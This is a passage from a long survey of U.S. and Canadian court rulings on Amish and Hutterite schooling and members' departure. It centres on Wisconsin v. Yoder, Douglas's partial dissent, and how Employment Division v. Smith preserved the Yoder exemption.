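# Court rulings on religious communities' control over children's schooling and members' departure

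## The communities, the legal tests and the question of leaving

Courts in several countries have ruled on how far a religious community may control its children's schooling and how it may treat members who leave or are expelled. Many of the leading cases come from the United States and Canada and concern small Protestant groups that keep apart from wider society. The American cases are mainly about schools. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court excused Amish parents from sending their children to high school, and later litigants sought exemptions from particular books and lessons. The Canadian cases are mainly about property and expulsion, and the best known involve Hutterite colonies. Both lines of cases raise the problem of how to weigh a group's claims against those of its current and former adult members and those of children who have not yet chosen whether to belong.

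### The Amish and the Hutterites

Both groups descend from the Anabaptists, sixteenth-century Protestants who refused to baptise infants because they believed that only a person old enough to choose could join a church. Both still treat membership as a choice.

Most young people in Old Order Amish communities choose to take the baptismal vow between 18 and 22, after several weeks of instruction, according to *Religious Rituals*, part of Elizabethtown College's online guide to Amish life. They promise to uphold the Ordnung, the church's rules of conduct, for the rest of their lives. Members who break this promise face excommunication and shunning, the practice of limiting or ending contact with people who have left or been expelled.

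Shunning does not always stop members from talking to the offender, but they may not accept rides or goods from that person or sit at the same table for meals. Expulsion can lead to lifelong estrangement from family and friends, according to Elizabethtown College's *Church Discipline*, although anyone who confesses and changes their ways can return. The church disciplines only its own members, so a person who grows up Amish can leave before baptism without formal penalty but may face lifelong discipline for leaving afterward.

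The Amish also believe that salvation requires a life apart from the world, but each church-community keeps its own Ordnung, so practice varies widely. *Old Order Amish Education* (Johnson-Weiner, 2015) describes communities that let members carry mobile phones so that customers can reach them, and others that discourage telephone calls except in emergencies. In some settlements, well under half of the heads of household earn their living mainly by farming. By 2012, about 55,000 pupils attended some 2,000 private Amish schools in North America, most of which have one or two teachers and stop at the eighth grade, when pupils are about 14. Children in the strictest groups study little beyond English spelling, reading, arithmetic and German, while more liberal settlements add art, social studies and health.

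The Hutterites, who take their name from the sixteenth-century leader Jakob Hutter, carried separation further. They live in colonies, mostly on the Canadian prairies and the northern plains of the United States. A typical colony is a large farm with roughly a hundred people. The colony holds all property, a practice called community of goods and modelled on the Book of Acts, in which the first Christians held everything in common. Members work without wages, and the colony feeds, houses and clothes them and looks after them in old age.

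Young Hutterites also join by adult baptism, and colonies, like Amish churches, exclude members who break the rules and take them back after repentance. The two communities differ in the exit cost, which is whatever a person loses by leaving: property, work, family contact or standing. An Amish family owns its house and farm or business, and a man who leaves keeps them. A Hutterite who leaves for good ordinarily has no claim to a share of the colony's property, no matter how many years he or she worked there.

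### Pierce, Prince and Sherbert

American lawyers argue most of these disputes as free exercise cases, which concern the right to practise a religion. The First Amendment protects that right against the federal government, and the Fourteenth Amendment extends the protection to actions by the states. Much of the reasoning in the later school cases comes from three Supreme Court decisions older than *Yoder*.

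In 1922 Oregon's voters adopted a law that would have required nearly all children between 8 and 16 to attend public schools until they finished the eighth grade. A Catholic teaching order and a military academy, both already losing pupils, sued to stop it and won in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters* (1925). The justices found that the law unreasonably interfered with the liberty of parents and guardians to direct the upbringing and education of their children. "The child is not the mere creature of the State," they wrote. The ruling rested on the Fourteenth Amendment's general protection of liberty, and the military academy had no religious claim, though people often cite *Pierce* as a charter for religious schooling. No one in the case disputed that a state may inspect schools, require attendance at some school and insist on subjects essential to good citizenship.

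In *Prince v. Massachusetts* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Sarah Prince, a Jehovah's Witness who had let her nine-year-old niece and ward, Betty Simmons, offer religious magazines to passers-by on a street in Brockton one evening in December 1941. State law barred girls under 18 from selling anything in the street. The majority relied on the state's role as parens patriae, its power to protect people, such as children, who cannot protect themselves. It said the state may use this power to require school attendance and restrict child labour even where a parent objects on grounds of conscience. The justices conceded that the same ban would be invalid if it applied to adults, but they reasoned that parents who are free to make martyrs of themselves may not make martyrs of children too young to choose.

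The justices disagreed about how much harm the state has to prove. Justice Frank Murphy, who dissented, wanted convincing evidence of a grave and immediate danger and saw none. Betty had stood near her aunt on an orderly street, doing what she herself believed God had commanded. The majority accepted much weaker evidence, the general risks that streets pose to children, but it limited the ruling to preaching in public places and did not extend it to other kinds of religious training. Later courts could therefore cite *Prince* for its strong statement of state power, although its holding was very narrow.

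The test that the U.S. Supreme Court would apply in *Yoder* came from *Sherbert v. Verner* (1963), a dispute over unemployment benefits. South Carolina had denied benefits to Adell Sherbert, a Seventh-day Adventist who lost her job because she would not work on Saturdays, her Sabbath, and could not find another that left Saturdays free. The majority first asked whether the denial burdened her religion, meaning that it interfered seriously enough that the state had to justify it. The majority found that it did, because she had to give up either her benefits or her Sabbath, a choice the justices compared to a fine for Saturday worship. The state therefore had to show that it had a compelling interest and that no alternative regulation would protect that interest. South Carolina cited only the possibility that some claimants would fake religious objections, and it had no proof that any did.

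This is the compelling interest test. The Pew Research Center notes that before *Sherbert*, the requirement had appeared only in cases about free speech and racial discrimination. Justice John Marshall Harlan argued in dissent that extending it to religious exemptions was a mistake. South Carolina refused benefits to anyone who was unavailable for work for personal reasons, and he objected that the Court was forcing the state to make an exception for religious reasons alone. His complaint also applies to school exemptions, since parents who object to high school for secular reasons don't qualify for them.

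The test no longer covers every free exercise claim. In *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), a case about the ritual use of the drug peyote, the Court held that the Free Exercise Clause does not excuse anyone from obeying a "valid and neutral law of general applicability" (quoted by the National Constitution Center). Religious parents can still seek exemptions, because Justice Antonin Scalia's opinion set apart cases in which a law burdens free exercise together with another constitutional right, such as the parental right in *Pierce*. Johnson-Weiner notes that some scholars suspect this exception exists to protect *Yoder*. On 3 November 2026 the Court heard *St. Mary Catholic Parish v. Roy*, in which Catholic preschools want money from a Colorado programme without following its equal-opportunity rules on admissions. A win for the preschools could narrow *Smith* further, according to *Supreme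 Court hears challenge to Catholic preschools' exclusion from Colo.-funded program* (Whitehurst and Kunzelman, 2026).

### Canada before and after the Charter

Until 1982, Canadians who objected to a provincial law on religious grounds could not invoke a constitutional guarantee like the First Amendment. The Canadian Bill of Rights of 1960 was an ordinary statute and applied only to federal law. Lawyers instead argued about whether the province or the federal government had the power to pass the law.

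Alberta's Communal Properties Act of 1955 restricted the land that groups such as the Hutterites and the Doukhobors, a pacifist sect from Russia, could own communally. Anyone who wanted land for a new colony needed the province's permission. Opponents argued that the Act was a law about religion, which only the federal Parliament could make. The Supreme Court of Canada unanimously upheld it as a law about land, which was a provincial matter, even if the Act incidentally affected religion. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Communal Properties Act Case* treats the decision as proof that the Court's protection of fundamental freedoms was then technical and superficial. That criticism seems fair, since the burden on the colonies played almost no part in the result.

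A dispute between a colony and one of its own members was even further from constitutional law, because neither side was the government. A judge could enforce only the rights that private parties hold against each other. A colony's written articles bound its members and looked like a contract. Its land, buildings and machinery belonged to a corporation or to trustees who held them for the colony's purposes. The member usually wanted a share of those assets or the right to keep living in the colony. So the lawyers argued about what the articles provided and who owned the property, and religion came up mainly to explain why members had agreed to terms that few other people would accept.

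The Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms changed the first kind of case in 1982. Section 2(a) guarantees freedom of conscience and religion. Under the test set out in the Department of Justice Canada's *Section 2(a)*, a claimant must sincerely hold a belief or follow a practice connected with religion, and the state's measure must interfere with it in more than a trivial way. The government can then defend the measure under section 1 of the Charter, where a court decides whether the limit is proportionate to its purpose. The threshold for a claim is deliberately low, so the dispute tends to centre on justification. Parents may bring up their children in their faith and choose religious schooling, but the state can restrict them where the child's best interests require it. For example, in *R. v. Jones* (1986), the Supreme Court of Canada found no violation in a rule requiring parents to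 apply for an exemption before educating children outside the ordinary schools.

The Charter changed the second kind of case much less, because it binds governments. A colony can invoke it against a province, as the Hutterian Brethren of Wilson Colony did when Alberta required a photograph on every driving licence. They lost in 2009, partly because the majority thought the rule left them a meaningful choice about how to live by their beliefs. But a member cannot invoke the Charter directly against a colony. Judges should develop private law in keeping with the Charter's values, but a Hutterite expelled from a colony today would still have to argue mainly from contract, trust and property law.

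### The community, the member and the child

Those who stay in a community have an interest in its survival. They need to pass the faith on to their children, and in a Hutterite colony they also need to keep the farm undivided. Canadian judges take this interest seriously. The Department of Justice Canada cites a ruling that measures which disrupt the vitality of religious communities interfere profoundly with religious freedom. But the same court has held that a law's effect on a community does not turn one person's claim into a group right. An adult member wants to live by the faith and may one day want to stop. A child needs care and schooling now, and has an interest in being able to choose later.

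American judges have not consistently considered the child's own interests. In *Pierce*, the Catholic order's claims included the child's right to influence the parents' choice of school, but the Court decided the case without relying on that right. In *Prince*, the majority distinguished the child's liberty to practise her faith from her guardian's liberty to teach it, and weighed both against society's interest in her welfare. In *Yoder*, Justice William O. Douglas objected that his colleagues had assumed only the parents and the state had interests at stake, according to The Free Speech Center's *Wisconsin v. Yoder (1972)*. The inconsistency arises partly because parents in these cases are members with rights of their own and also speak for the child. The difference between these roles tends to become apparent only when the child disagrees or one parent leaves.

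An exit right is a member's legal freedom to leave. Every adult in these cases has one, since no American or Canadian court would order an adult to stay in a church or a colony, but a member may lack the education or money to use it. Suppose an Amish man leaves at 20, before baptism. He keeps his savings and nobody shuns him, but his schooling ended at the eighth grade, and Johnson-Weiner writes that educating children for an Amish world "means not preparing them for a non-Amish life." Now suppose a Hutterite woman leaves at 40 with a high school diploma. She can apply for more jobs than he can, but she may have no house, savings or tools to live on until her first wages arrive. Money can pay for late training, and training can earn money, so having one partly makes up for lacking the other. A member with neither may have no practical way to leave.

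It is uncertain how badly the schooling handicaps people who leave. Johnson-Weiner reports that pupils in the more progressive Amish settlements that use standardised tests do about as well as public-school pupils. But there are no comparable results for the most traditional schools, where the curriculum is narrowest and the worry is greatest.

Defenders of community of goods can reasonably argue that members accepted the property terms as adults, and that no colony could hold its land in common for long if each person who left took a share. But this consent depends partly on schooling. Someone who left school at 14 with no qualification for other work, then takes a lifelong vow at 20, agrees to it with few alternatives in view. The two more years of school that Wisconsin wanted the Amish to provide might widen those alternatives.

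## Wisconsin v. Yoder: the Amish exemption from high school

Wisconsin required parents to keep their children in public or private school until the end of the term in which they turned 16. Amish parents in New Glarus sent their children only through the eighth grade. Three fathers were criminally charged, and the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for them in 1972. The case concerned only one or two years of schooling, but the justices had to decide how much a state must prove before it overrides a religious community's plans for its children.

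### From New Glarus to the Supreme Court

Old Order Amish families began settling around New Glarus in the mid-1960s. Some came from Iowa to escape a similar dispute over schools, according to Berry (2005), a review of the historian Shawn Francis Peters's book on the case. Jonas Yoder, a hog farmer, came from Ohio. His first quarrel with the public schools was about gym class, according to *Supreme Court Lecture Recalls Amish School Case* (Walsh, 2011), a report on a talk by Peters. Yoder's daughters had to change from their plain dress into gym uniforms and shower at school afterwards, which he thought immodest. By August 1968 the Amish had opened their own schools for the first eight grades.

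The district stood to lose about $20,000 in state aid because the Amish pupils would be gone before the September count. The superintendent asked the parents to send their children back until the count was over. They refused, and he pushed county officials to prosecute. *High Court Hears Amish School Case* (MacKaye, 1971) reported testimony that the district's administrator signed the complaint immediately after learning about the new Amish school.

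The timing looks bad, and it troubled even Justice Heffernan, who cast the only vote against the fathers in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Yoder* (1971). He saw "strong evidence" that the officials had wanted the aid rather than the children's education. William Ball, the fathers' lawyer, later repeated that passage almost word for word to the U.S. Supreme Court, according to WORLD's *Amish education case set religious liberty legal standards*.

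But the pupils whose departure cost the district money were in the lower grades, and their parents broke no law, since Wisconsin accepted private schools. The charges concerned three older children who had finished the eighth grade and stayed at home: Frieda Yoder and Barbara Miller, both 15, and Vernon Yutzy, 14. Prosecuting their fathers may have been a way to pressure or punish the Amish, but it could not have recovered much of the $20,000. The officials' motives also mattered little in law, because the compelling interest test depends on the strength of the state's interest.

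The Amish had first asked the Wisconsin legislature for an exemption but did not get one, partly because school officials opposed it. On 23 October 1968 the state charged Yoder, Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy. The three hesitated to defend themselves because their church opposes going to court. William Lindholm, a Lutheran pastor who had founded a committee to defend the Amish, offered them a lawyer and, according to Peters, reminded them that the Apostle Paul had appealed to Rome when the authorities prosecuted him. Church leaders decided that answering a charge was different from starting a lawsuit.

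The county court found that the attendance law interfered with the fathers' sincere beliefs but was a reasonable use of state power, and it fined each man $5. A circuit court agreed. In January 1971 the state supreme court voted six to one to reverse the convictions. Wisconsin's attorney general appealed because he feared that other groups would challenge school regulations too.

The U.S. Supreme Court heard argument on 8 December 1971 and ruled on 15 May 1972. Only seven justices took part because two seats were empty when the case was argued. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote for six of them. Justice William O. Douglas dissented in part, over the children's own wishes, so some accounts give the vote as 7–0 and others as 6–1.

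### What each side had to prove

Under the test from *Sherbert*, people who seek an exemption must show that a law burdens their religion, and the state must then justify the burden. Burger broadly followed that sequence but asked more of the Amish than the test required.

The fathers first had to show that their beliefs were sincere. Wisconsin had formally conceded this, so they didn't have to argue it.

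The parents also had to show that their objection was religious and not a preference for country life. Wisconsin argued that keeping teenagers out of high school was a way of living, not an act of worship. Courts in Kansas, Ohio and Pennsylvania had ruled against Amish parents on similar reasoning. Ball answered with the testimony of John Hostetler, a Temple University scholar who had grown up Amish. Hostetler explained that the Amish tie salvation to separation from the world, so whatever keeps them apart has religious meaning. Burger accepted this. In the majority's view, a secular critic of modern society such as Henry David Thoreau, who withdrew to Walden Pond, would have failed at this step because his reasons were philosophical.

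The fathers then had to show that high school would seriously harm their religion. Burger reasoned that high schools emphasized competition, intellectual distinction and worldly success, while the Amish valued humility, manual work and the welfare of the community. High school would also take Amish children away at the age when they learned adult work and moved towards baptism. Hostetler testified that if the Amish had to accept the values of a regular high school, "their religion will be destroyed", according to *U.S. Supreme Court Case*, an article that Pastor Lindholm wrote before the ruling. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had already noted that Amish families in other states sold their farms and moved when officials enforced similar laws.

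The weak point in this argument is that Wisconsin never insisted on a public high school. Heffernan thought the Amish could open their own vocational school to teach farming and religion alongside English and mathematics. He cited Hostetler's own book, which reported that about 50 Amish vocational schools were already operating in 1967. Given this option, Peters also finds it highly questionable that the law threatened the faith. According to Berry, he concludes that Ball's team had simply outlawyered the state's.

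In reply, the Wisconsin majority found that the Amish regard any high school, public or private, as an obstacle to salvation. Johnson-Weiner likewise notes that some communities object to longer formal schooling as such. The 50 vocational schools are hard to reconcile with this objection, but they often required very little. Under Pennsylvania's plan, pupils of 14 and over who had finished the eighth grade spent as little as three hours a week in class and did farm and household projects the rest of the time. Heffernan's proposed compromise was therefore workable only if the state accepted something close to what Amish teenagers already did. The existence of such a compromise arguably hurt Wisconsin's case, since a state that relies on a compelling interest must choose the less restrictive way of serving it.

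Winning the case didn't save the New Glarus community. Most of its roughly 200 members, including Yoder, moved away within a few years. Peters gives several reasons, including a quarrel between conservative and progressive members over whether they should have gone to court.

Once the fathers had shown a serious burden, Wisconsin had to justify it. The state said that schooling made people self-reliant and able to take part in society, and kept young teenagers out of the labour market. Burger agreed that these aims were important. But he asked what Wisconsin would lose by exempting the Amish in particular, which he thought depended on what Amish children did instead of going to school.

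Nearly all the evidence on this came from the defence. Donald Erickson, an education professor at the University of Chicago, testified that the Amish taught by doing and probably did it better than most people. A former county sheriff knew of no Amish teenager arrested for a crime, and the county's welfare director knew of no Amish person who had drawn public assistance. Lindholm writes that the prosecution called witnesses only to establish that the children weren't attending New Glarus High School. Lindholm was a partisan, but Peters also faults the state's lawyers for leaving the trial record to chance.

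Wisconsin's position weakened further at oral argument. Burger asked the state's lawyer, John Calhoun, whether he would still be before the Court if Amish training brought 16-year-olds to at least the same level in agriculture as a vocational school. Calhoun conceded that the Amish pupils satisfied state standards, according to WORLD, and fell back on arguing that legislators, not parents, should decide what education children receive. That was a serious argument about democratic authority, but it could not help Wisconsin much under a test that required proof of harm from an exemption.

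In the opinion, Burger described Amish vocational training as "ideal", citing undisputed expert testimony. He also thought that work on a family farm by children aged 14 to 16 was at the edge of what child labour laws were meant to prevent.

The evidence was weaker than this suggests. Hostetler reported that Amish pupils scored slightly above the norm in basic skills. According to Johnson-Weiner, the economist William Fischel has since pointed out that the tests covered only subjects taught in Amish schools, which left out science, and only schools that agreed to take part. The children tested were also still in the lower grades, so their scores could show that an Amish eighth-grader read and calculated well, but not what the same child learned on the farm over the next two years, the period at issue in the case.

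Burger also shifted part of the burden of proof to the Amish. He found that they had shown their training was adequate, which he called even harder than proving the burden on their faith. He wrote that the state had to explain "with more particularity" how an exemption would damage its interest, but only "in light of this convincing showing". In *Sherbert*, the claimant had not needed to show that the state could manage without its rule. A religious group that cannot prove the quality of its own teaching might therefore lose under *Yoder* even if the state has proved very little.

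The last element was how little additional schooling the state required. Amish children usually finished the eighth grade at about 14, and Wisconsin required one or two more years. Raley (2011), in *Yoder Revisited*, counts eight places where the majority stressed how short this period was. Its shortness mattered most to Justice Byron White, who called the departure from the state's requirements "relatively slight" in a concurrence that Justices William Brennan and Potter Stewart joined. These three supplied half of the six votes for Burger's opinion. Wisconsin has since raised its leaving age to 18, with narrow exceptions, so the difference would now be about four years, which White might not have called slight.

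### Children who leave

Wisconsin also argued that an exemption would leave children who later left the Amish community without the education they needed for life outside it.

Burger called the state's concern about children who later left the Amish "highly speculative". He found no specific evidence that the Amish were losing members, and none that people who did leave would become burdens on society. He expected their farm training, reliability and habits of hard work to help them find jobs. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had already refused to impose a worldly education on all Amish children for the "dubious benefit" of a few who might later reject the religion.

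White, by contrast, wrote that the record did contain evidence of many children leaving the faith when they came of age. He also thought the state had a legitimate interest in giving Amish children "an option other than the life they have led in the past" (quoted in Raley). He still voted for the fathers because Wisconsin had not shown that leaving school after the eighth grade would stunt children intellectually or stop them from learning academic skills later.

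Burger and White were partly answering different questions. To judge the state's argument, a court would need to know how many Amish children leave and how those who leave get on. White had some evidence about departures, and Heffernan had also asserted, without giving a figure, that "large numbers" left each year. Neither side produced systematic evidence of how they fared. Lindholm wrote that two former Amishmen on his committee held doctorates and that people who left had no difficulty finding a place in the larger society. Hostetler had left too and become a professor. But people with doctorates are not a fair sample of those who left school at 14, and anyone who had struggled was much less likely to serve on a defence committee or testify.

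So the record could not settle the point. Wisconsin could hardly have studied departures from New Glarus, where the Amish had lived for only a few years, but it could have looked for former members in Ohio, Iowa or Pennsylvania. Peters thinks a better trial record might have changed the result. Because the state had to prove harm, the lack of evidence counted against it. The compelling interest test is supposed to work that way, and it makes sense when the person who wants the exemption also bears the risk. Here the fathers wanted the exemption, but the children, who had no part in the litigation strategy, would bear the consequences of any mistake about life outside the community.

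Raley cites a later estimate by the sociologist Donald Kraybill that more than 90 per cent of young people raised Amish stay. At that rate, up to 5,500 of the 55,000 pupils who attended Amish schools in 2012 would eventually leave. Burger could have taken the estimate as proof that few children need preparing for another life, but Raley takes it as proof that short schooling keeps them in the community. He quotes elders who admit that ending school at the eighth grade limits children and helps the community keep them.

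Raley is probably right that some Amish people value the exemption for this reason, but relies mainly on what elders and scholars say the short schooling is for, which doesn't show how much it affects retention. A proper test would compare retention before and after 1972, or between settlements with longer and shorter schooling. Family ties, shunning after baptism and the appeal of the life itself would also keep people in the community.

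His doubts about White's assumption that people can easily catch up later are better supported, although his figures come from a very different population. At one urban high school in California, 31 per cent of dropouts re-enrolled within five years and about 18 per cent graduated. Someone who left an Amish school because everyone did may be a more willing student than a typical dropout, but may have no relative who can help with an application form.

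### Old, orderly and self-sufficient groups

Burger openly admired the Amish. He relied on their three centuries as an identifiable sect and their long success as a self-sufficient part of American society, adding that "probably few other religious groups or sects" could make such a showing. Canopy Forum's *Yoders Rumspringa* finds sentimentality in the opinion and an admiration for the quaintness of Amish life. The obvious criticism is that the ruling favours groups that are old, orderly and self-sufficient over others whose members are just as sincere. A sect founded 20 years ago could not show such a long history, and a poor congregation with some members on public benefits could not have called Green County's welfare director as a witness, as the Amish did.

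Critics could soon point to examples in the lower courts. In *Duro v. District Attorney* (1983), a federal appeals court refused to apply *Yoder* to Pentecostal parents because the decision had rested on the unique circumstances of the Amish. State courts in Ohio and West Virginia ruled against Christian parents who taught their children at home. The Ohio judges said these children, unlike the Amish, were not training for life in a farming community whose members all shared one creed.

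Heffernan accused the Wisconsin majority of treating the Amish as noble savages. He quoted passages from Hostetler's book on drinking, rowdiness and suicide in Amish settlements, though he admitted that they did not describe New Glarus in particular. He argued that Amish society, like any other, had good and bad in it, and that a myth was a poor reason to deny children an education.

Burger's defenders reasonably reply that Wisconsin had made these facts relevant. The state argued that children needed high school to become self-supporting, so the fathers showed that Amish adults supported themselves. It also argued that schooling produced responsible citizens, so they called the sheriff as a witness. In Burger's view, as Berry summarises it, the Amish were already achieving what the law was meant to achieve. On this reading, the long history of the Amish is simply evidence. A court can examine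 the results when a community has raised its children in much the same way for generations, but it has only a prediction to go on when the group is new. The Wisconsin judges added that false claims would be easy to detect because the Amish were so distinctive.

This answers much of the criticism but not all of it. Self-sufficiency and low crime are relevant to whether eight grades are enough. Three centuries of existence are less directly relevant, and were not needed to prove sincerity, which the state had conceded. The evidence also came from adults who had stayed, and included almost nothing about people who had left, the group the state was most worried about. Even if each fact was relevant, together they let a group with an unusual past and good statistics get an exemption that a newer or poorer group cannot.

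Some scholars approve of this. Mark Movsesian, whose work Canopy Forum discusses, warns against extending *Yoder* to "new Thoreaus", people with individual beliefs that no community has tested over time. The worry is reasonable where an untested practice might hurt a child. It is less persuasive as a general rule, because a community can survive even if its practices are bad for some of the people who grow up with them.

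Raley argues that the case for the exemption has weakened because the evidence behind it has changed. About two-thirds of Amish breadwinners had left farming by the time he wrote, and many teenagers who finish the eighth grade go to work in woodworking shops and sawmills, which are far more dangerous than the average workplace. In 2004 Congress relaxed child labour law so that teenagers legally exempt from further schooling could take such jobs. Some Amish factory workers in Indiana claimed unemployment benefits after losing their jobs in the recession of the late 2000s. Raley concludes that the Amish would probably fail the *Sherbert* test today.

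Fischel makes a related complaint about the ruling's effect on the Amish themselves, telling Dartmouth (2012) that it had "locked the Amish in amber in a way that's not in their interest anymore". Johnson-Weiner would dispute that image. She describes Amish schools growing more varied since 1972, and finds Raley's claim that communities use *Yoder* to hold people back too simple because it ignores differences among communities.

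Her own, more basic criticism is that Burger relied on two findings that are in tension: that the Amish had to stay apart from worldly influence, and that their training met the state's own goals. The most separate communities tend to be the least able or willing to offer an education that outsiders would call adequate, while the progressive settlements with good test results have more contact with the outside world. New Glarus could satisfy both findings partly because nobody at the trial distinguished between kinds of Amish community.

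Burger wrote that states could still set reasonable standards for the vocational training of Amish teenagers, but few officials have tried. Johnson-Weiner reports that there is little regulation of these programmes and that many communities have abandoned them.

Courts also do not always check whether the facts of 1972 still hold or are even relevant. In a West Virginia case about whether an infant should stay with the Amish family that had adopted his three sisters, the trial court cited *Yoder* as authority for protecting the Amish way of life. The state's highest court agreed in November 2025 that the boy should stay, but Justice Charles Trump wrote separately to object to the citation because, in his view, the two cases had nothing in common except that both involved the Amish.

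### How Smith kept Yoder

The Amish won under the test from *Sherbert*, but 18 years later, in *Employment Division v. Smith* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court stopped applying that test to most other religious claims. A private drug rehabilitation organisation had dismissed Alfred Smith and Galen Black for taking peyote at a ceremony of the Native American Church. Oregon refused them unemployment benefits, and they relied on *Sherbert*, which was also a benefits case.

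Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, distinguished the case from *Sherbert*. There, the state already considered each claimant's reasons for being out of work, so it needed a strong justification for refusing to count religious ones. Oregon's ban on peyote was a criminal law that applied to everyone, and Scalia thought that requiring the same justification for such laws would let each believer decide which ones to obey.

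Wisconsin's attendance law also applied to everyone and carried criminal penalties. By Scalia's reasoning, the Amish fathers would have lost without his exception for claims that combine free exercise with another constitutional right. Lawyers call this exception the hybrid rights theory. The fathers could add the parental right from *Pierce*, while Smith and Black had only a free exercise claim.

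*Yoder* offers some support for this reading. Burger wrote that a state needs more than a reasonable purpose when parental interests combine with a free exercise claim like that of the Amish. But he had also written, without mentioning parents, that a neutral law can violate the Constitution if it "unduly burdens the free exercise of religion". Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, who agreed with the result but rejected Scalia's reasoning, said that *Yoder* had expressly rejected the interpretation the majority was now adopting. She seems right about the history, since Burger worked through the *Sherbert* test and relied on free exercise at every stage. Scalia said the Court had never struck down anything under that test except refusals of unemployment benefits, which is true only if *Yoder* doesn't count.

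Justice David Souter later showed how hard the theory is to apply. If a claim is hybrid whenever it touches a second constitutional right, the exception would displace the rule, and Smith and Black could have used it, since a peyote ceremony is also an exercise of free association. But if the second right must be strong enough to win by itself, the parents would not need a free exercise claim at all.

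Federal appeals courts disagree about the theory. The Sixth Circuit called it "completely illogical", and the Second and Third Circuits treated Scalia's remarks as not binding. According to Raley, the Tenth Circuit accepts a hybrid claim if the second right is at least plausibly at stake.

*Smith* also cast doubt on the kind of inquiry Burger had conducted. Scalia said that judges should not decide how central a practice is to a religion, or weigh its importance against that of a general law. In *Yoder* the justices had considered expert testimony on these matters and based their ruling partly on it. Scalia had a point about the risks, because the more a court knows and likes about a religion, the easier it is to find its practices central and its members harmless. Critics of *Yoder* make much the same complaint.

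He accepted that leaving exemptions to legislatures would put small religions at a disadvantage to large ones. Legislatures treated the Amish unevenly. Wisconsin's turned them down, while those of Kansas and Pennsylvania changed their laws to accommodate them after the courts had ruled for the state.

Congress tried to restore the earlier test with the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993, which named *Sherbert* and *Yoder* as its models. In *City of Boerne v. Flores* (1997), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not impose the Act on the states. School attendance laws are state laws, so the Act could not help parents who wanted exemptions from them.

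*Smith* changed little for the Amish, who kept their exemption. Fischel suggests that state officials have been glad to avoid fighting them over schooling. Under *Smith*, lawyers for other religious parents often cited *Yoder* but seldom won with it, until the Supreme Court relied on it in ruling for Muslim and Christian parents in *Mahmoud v. Taylor* in 2025.

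## Whether the Amish children should have been asked

Only one of the three teenagers in *Yoder*, Frieda Yoder, testified at the trial. She said she was staying out of high school because of her religion. Justice Douglas thought her answer settled the case of her father, Jonas Yoder, and voted with the majority to exempt him. He dissented over Wallace Miller and Adin Yutzy because nobody had asked their children, Barbara Miller and Vernon Yutzy, what they wanted.

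### Douglas's partial dissent

Douglas agreed that high school conflicted with the Amish religion, but he objected that an exemption for the parents might override the religious freedom of a child who did not share their beliefs. The fathers' motion to dismiss the charges relied on their children's religious freedom as well as their own. Douglas reasoned that the Court could not accept the argument about the children without finding out what they believed.

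He cited recent decisions recognising that minors have constitutional rights. In *In re Gault* (1967) the Court had held that children accused of offences are entitled to fair procedure, and in *Tinker v. Des Moines* (1969) that pupils have a right to free speech. These precedents supported his argument less than he suggested, because the parents in both cases sided with their child, so neither decision established how a judge should rule when parent and child disagree.

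Douglas also thought the children had no other effective way to protect their rights. Rothschild (2025), in *The Right to Exit Religion*, explains why a separate lawsuit would be awkward. A pupil who wanted more schooling would have to be old enough to sue but young enough for the attendance law to cover her, and it is unclear whether she should sue her parents or the state.

Douglas would have let Wisconsin override the parents' objection if a child wanted to attend high school, provided the child was mature enough for a court to respect that wish. The Wisconsin Supreme Court had said that children can choose a religion when they reach the age of judgment. Douglas replied that nothing in the record showed that these teenagers had not reached it, and he cited psychologists who put the moral judgment of a 14-year-old close to an adult's. He wanted new hearings for Barbara and Vernon.

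Justice Douglas wrote that a child might want to be a pianist, an astronaut or an oceanographer, and that one whose parents ended her schooling at the eighth grade would be "forever barred" from the diversity of the modern world. "Forever" is an exaggeration, since a person who leaves the Amish at 20 can still study, though with more difficulty. Justice White gave a similar list of careers, including nuclear physicist and ballet dancer, but he wanted to know whether eight grades left them within reach, which did not depend on what any particular child said in court.

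### Why the other justices did not ask

Chief Justice Burger answered that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents, not the children, so the parents' right to free exercise determined whether the state could fine them. He added that the state had never tried the case on the theory that the fathers were keeping their children at home against the children's wishes.

This is a good answer as a matter of criminal procedure. The attendance law punished parents whether or not their children wanted to go to school, so the prosecutor had no reason to ask the children, and the fathers had no warning that their children's wishes might matter. It would have been hard on Miller and Yutzy to uphold their convictions because the record lacked evidence on that point. The answer is weaker as an account of what the Court was deciding. All three teenagers were past 16 by 1972, but the ruling on their fathers'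 fines also settled whether other Amish parents could keep younger children out of high school.

Burger said the ruling left open the case of a child who wants to attend high school against her parents' wishes. But he warned that a state with the power to "save" such a child by requiring two more years of school would largely determine her religious future. Rothschild objects that by declining to hear from the children, the Court in effect decided that a conflict between them and their parents would not matter. This objection seems too strong, because nothing in the ruling would have stopped a judge from listening to a child who came forward, even though the fathers won without any inquiry into their children's views. Burger's warning also applies to parents, who influence a child's religious future by keeping her out of school at least as much as the state does by sending her there.

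Justice Stewart, joined by Justice Brennan, thought the case did not raise this issue. He saw no sign in the record that the children's beliefs differed from their parents', and he said the case did not concern Amish children's right to attend high school if they wished. He quoted the end of Frieda's cross-examination, where she agreed that religion was her only reason for not attending school. Her answer was some evidence of her own views, but there was no evidence either way for Barbara and Vernon, and Stewart treated their silence as agreement.

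Wisconsin had argued on the children's behalf. According to Rothschild, the state relied in its brief on *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the school desegregation case, to argue that a child has a substantive right to education and that the Amish child was losing this right to "the theocratic society into which he was born". But the state was arguing about what children were owed, and it did not show that any of the three wanted more school. A year after *Yoder*, in *San Antonio Independent School District v. Rodriguez* (1973), the Court declined to treat education as a fundamental right under the federal Constitution, which left later lawyers with little legal basis for the same argument.

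Rothschild nonetheless reads *Yoder* as a decision that protects a child's ability to leave. He counts four justices whose votes depended on it: White, Brennan and Stewart, who were satisfied with eight grades of basic education, and Douglas, who was satisfied by Frieda's testimony. The count is generous, because the first three also joined Burger's opinion and Douglas voted against two of the three fathers. Only Douglas thought a court should ask the children, but Rothschild is right that other justices also worried about those who might leave.

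### Feinberg and the open future

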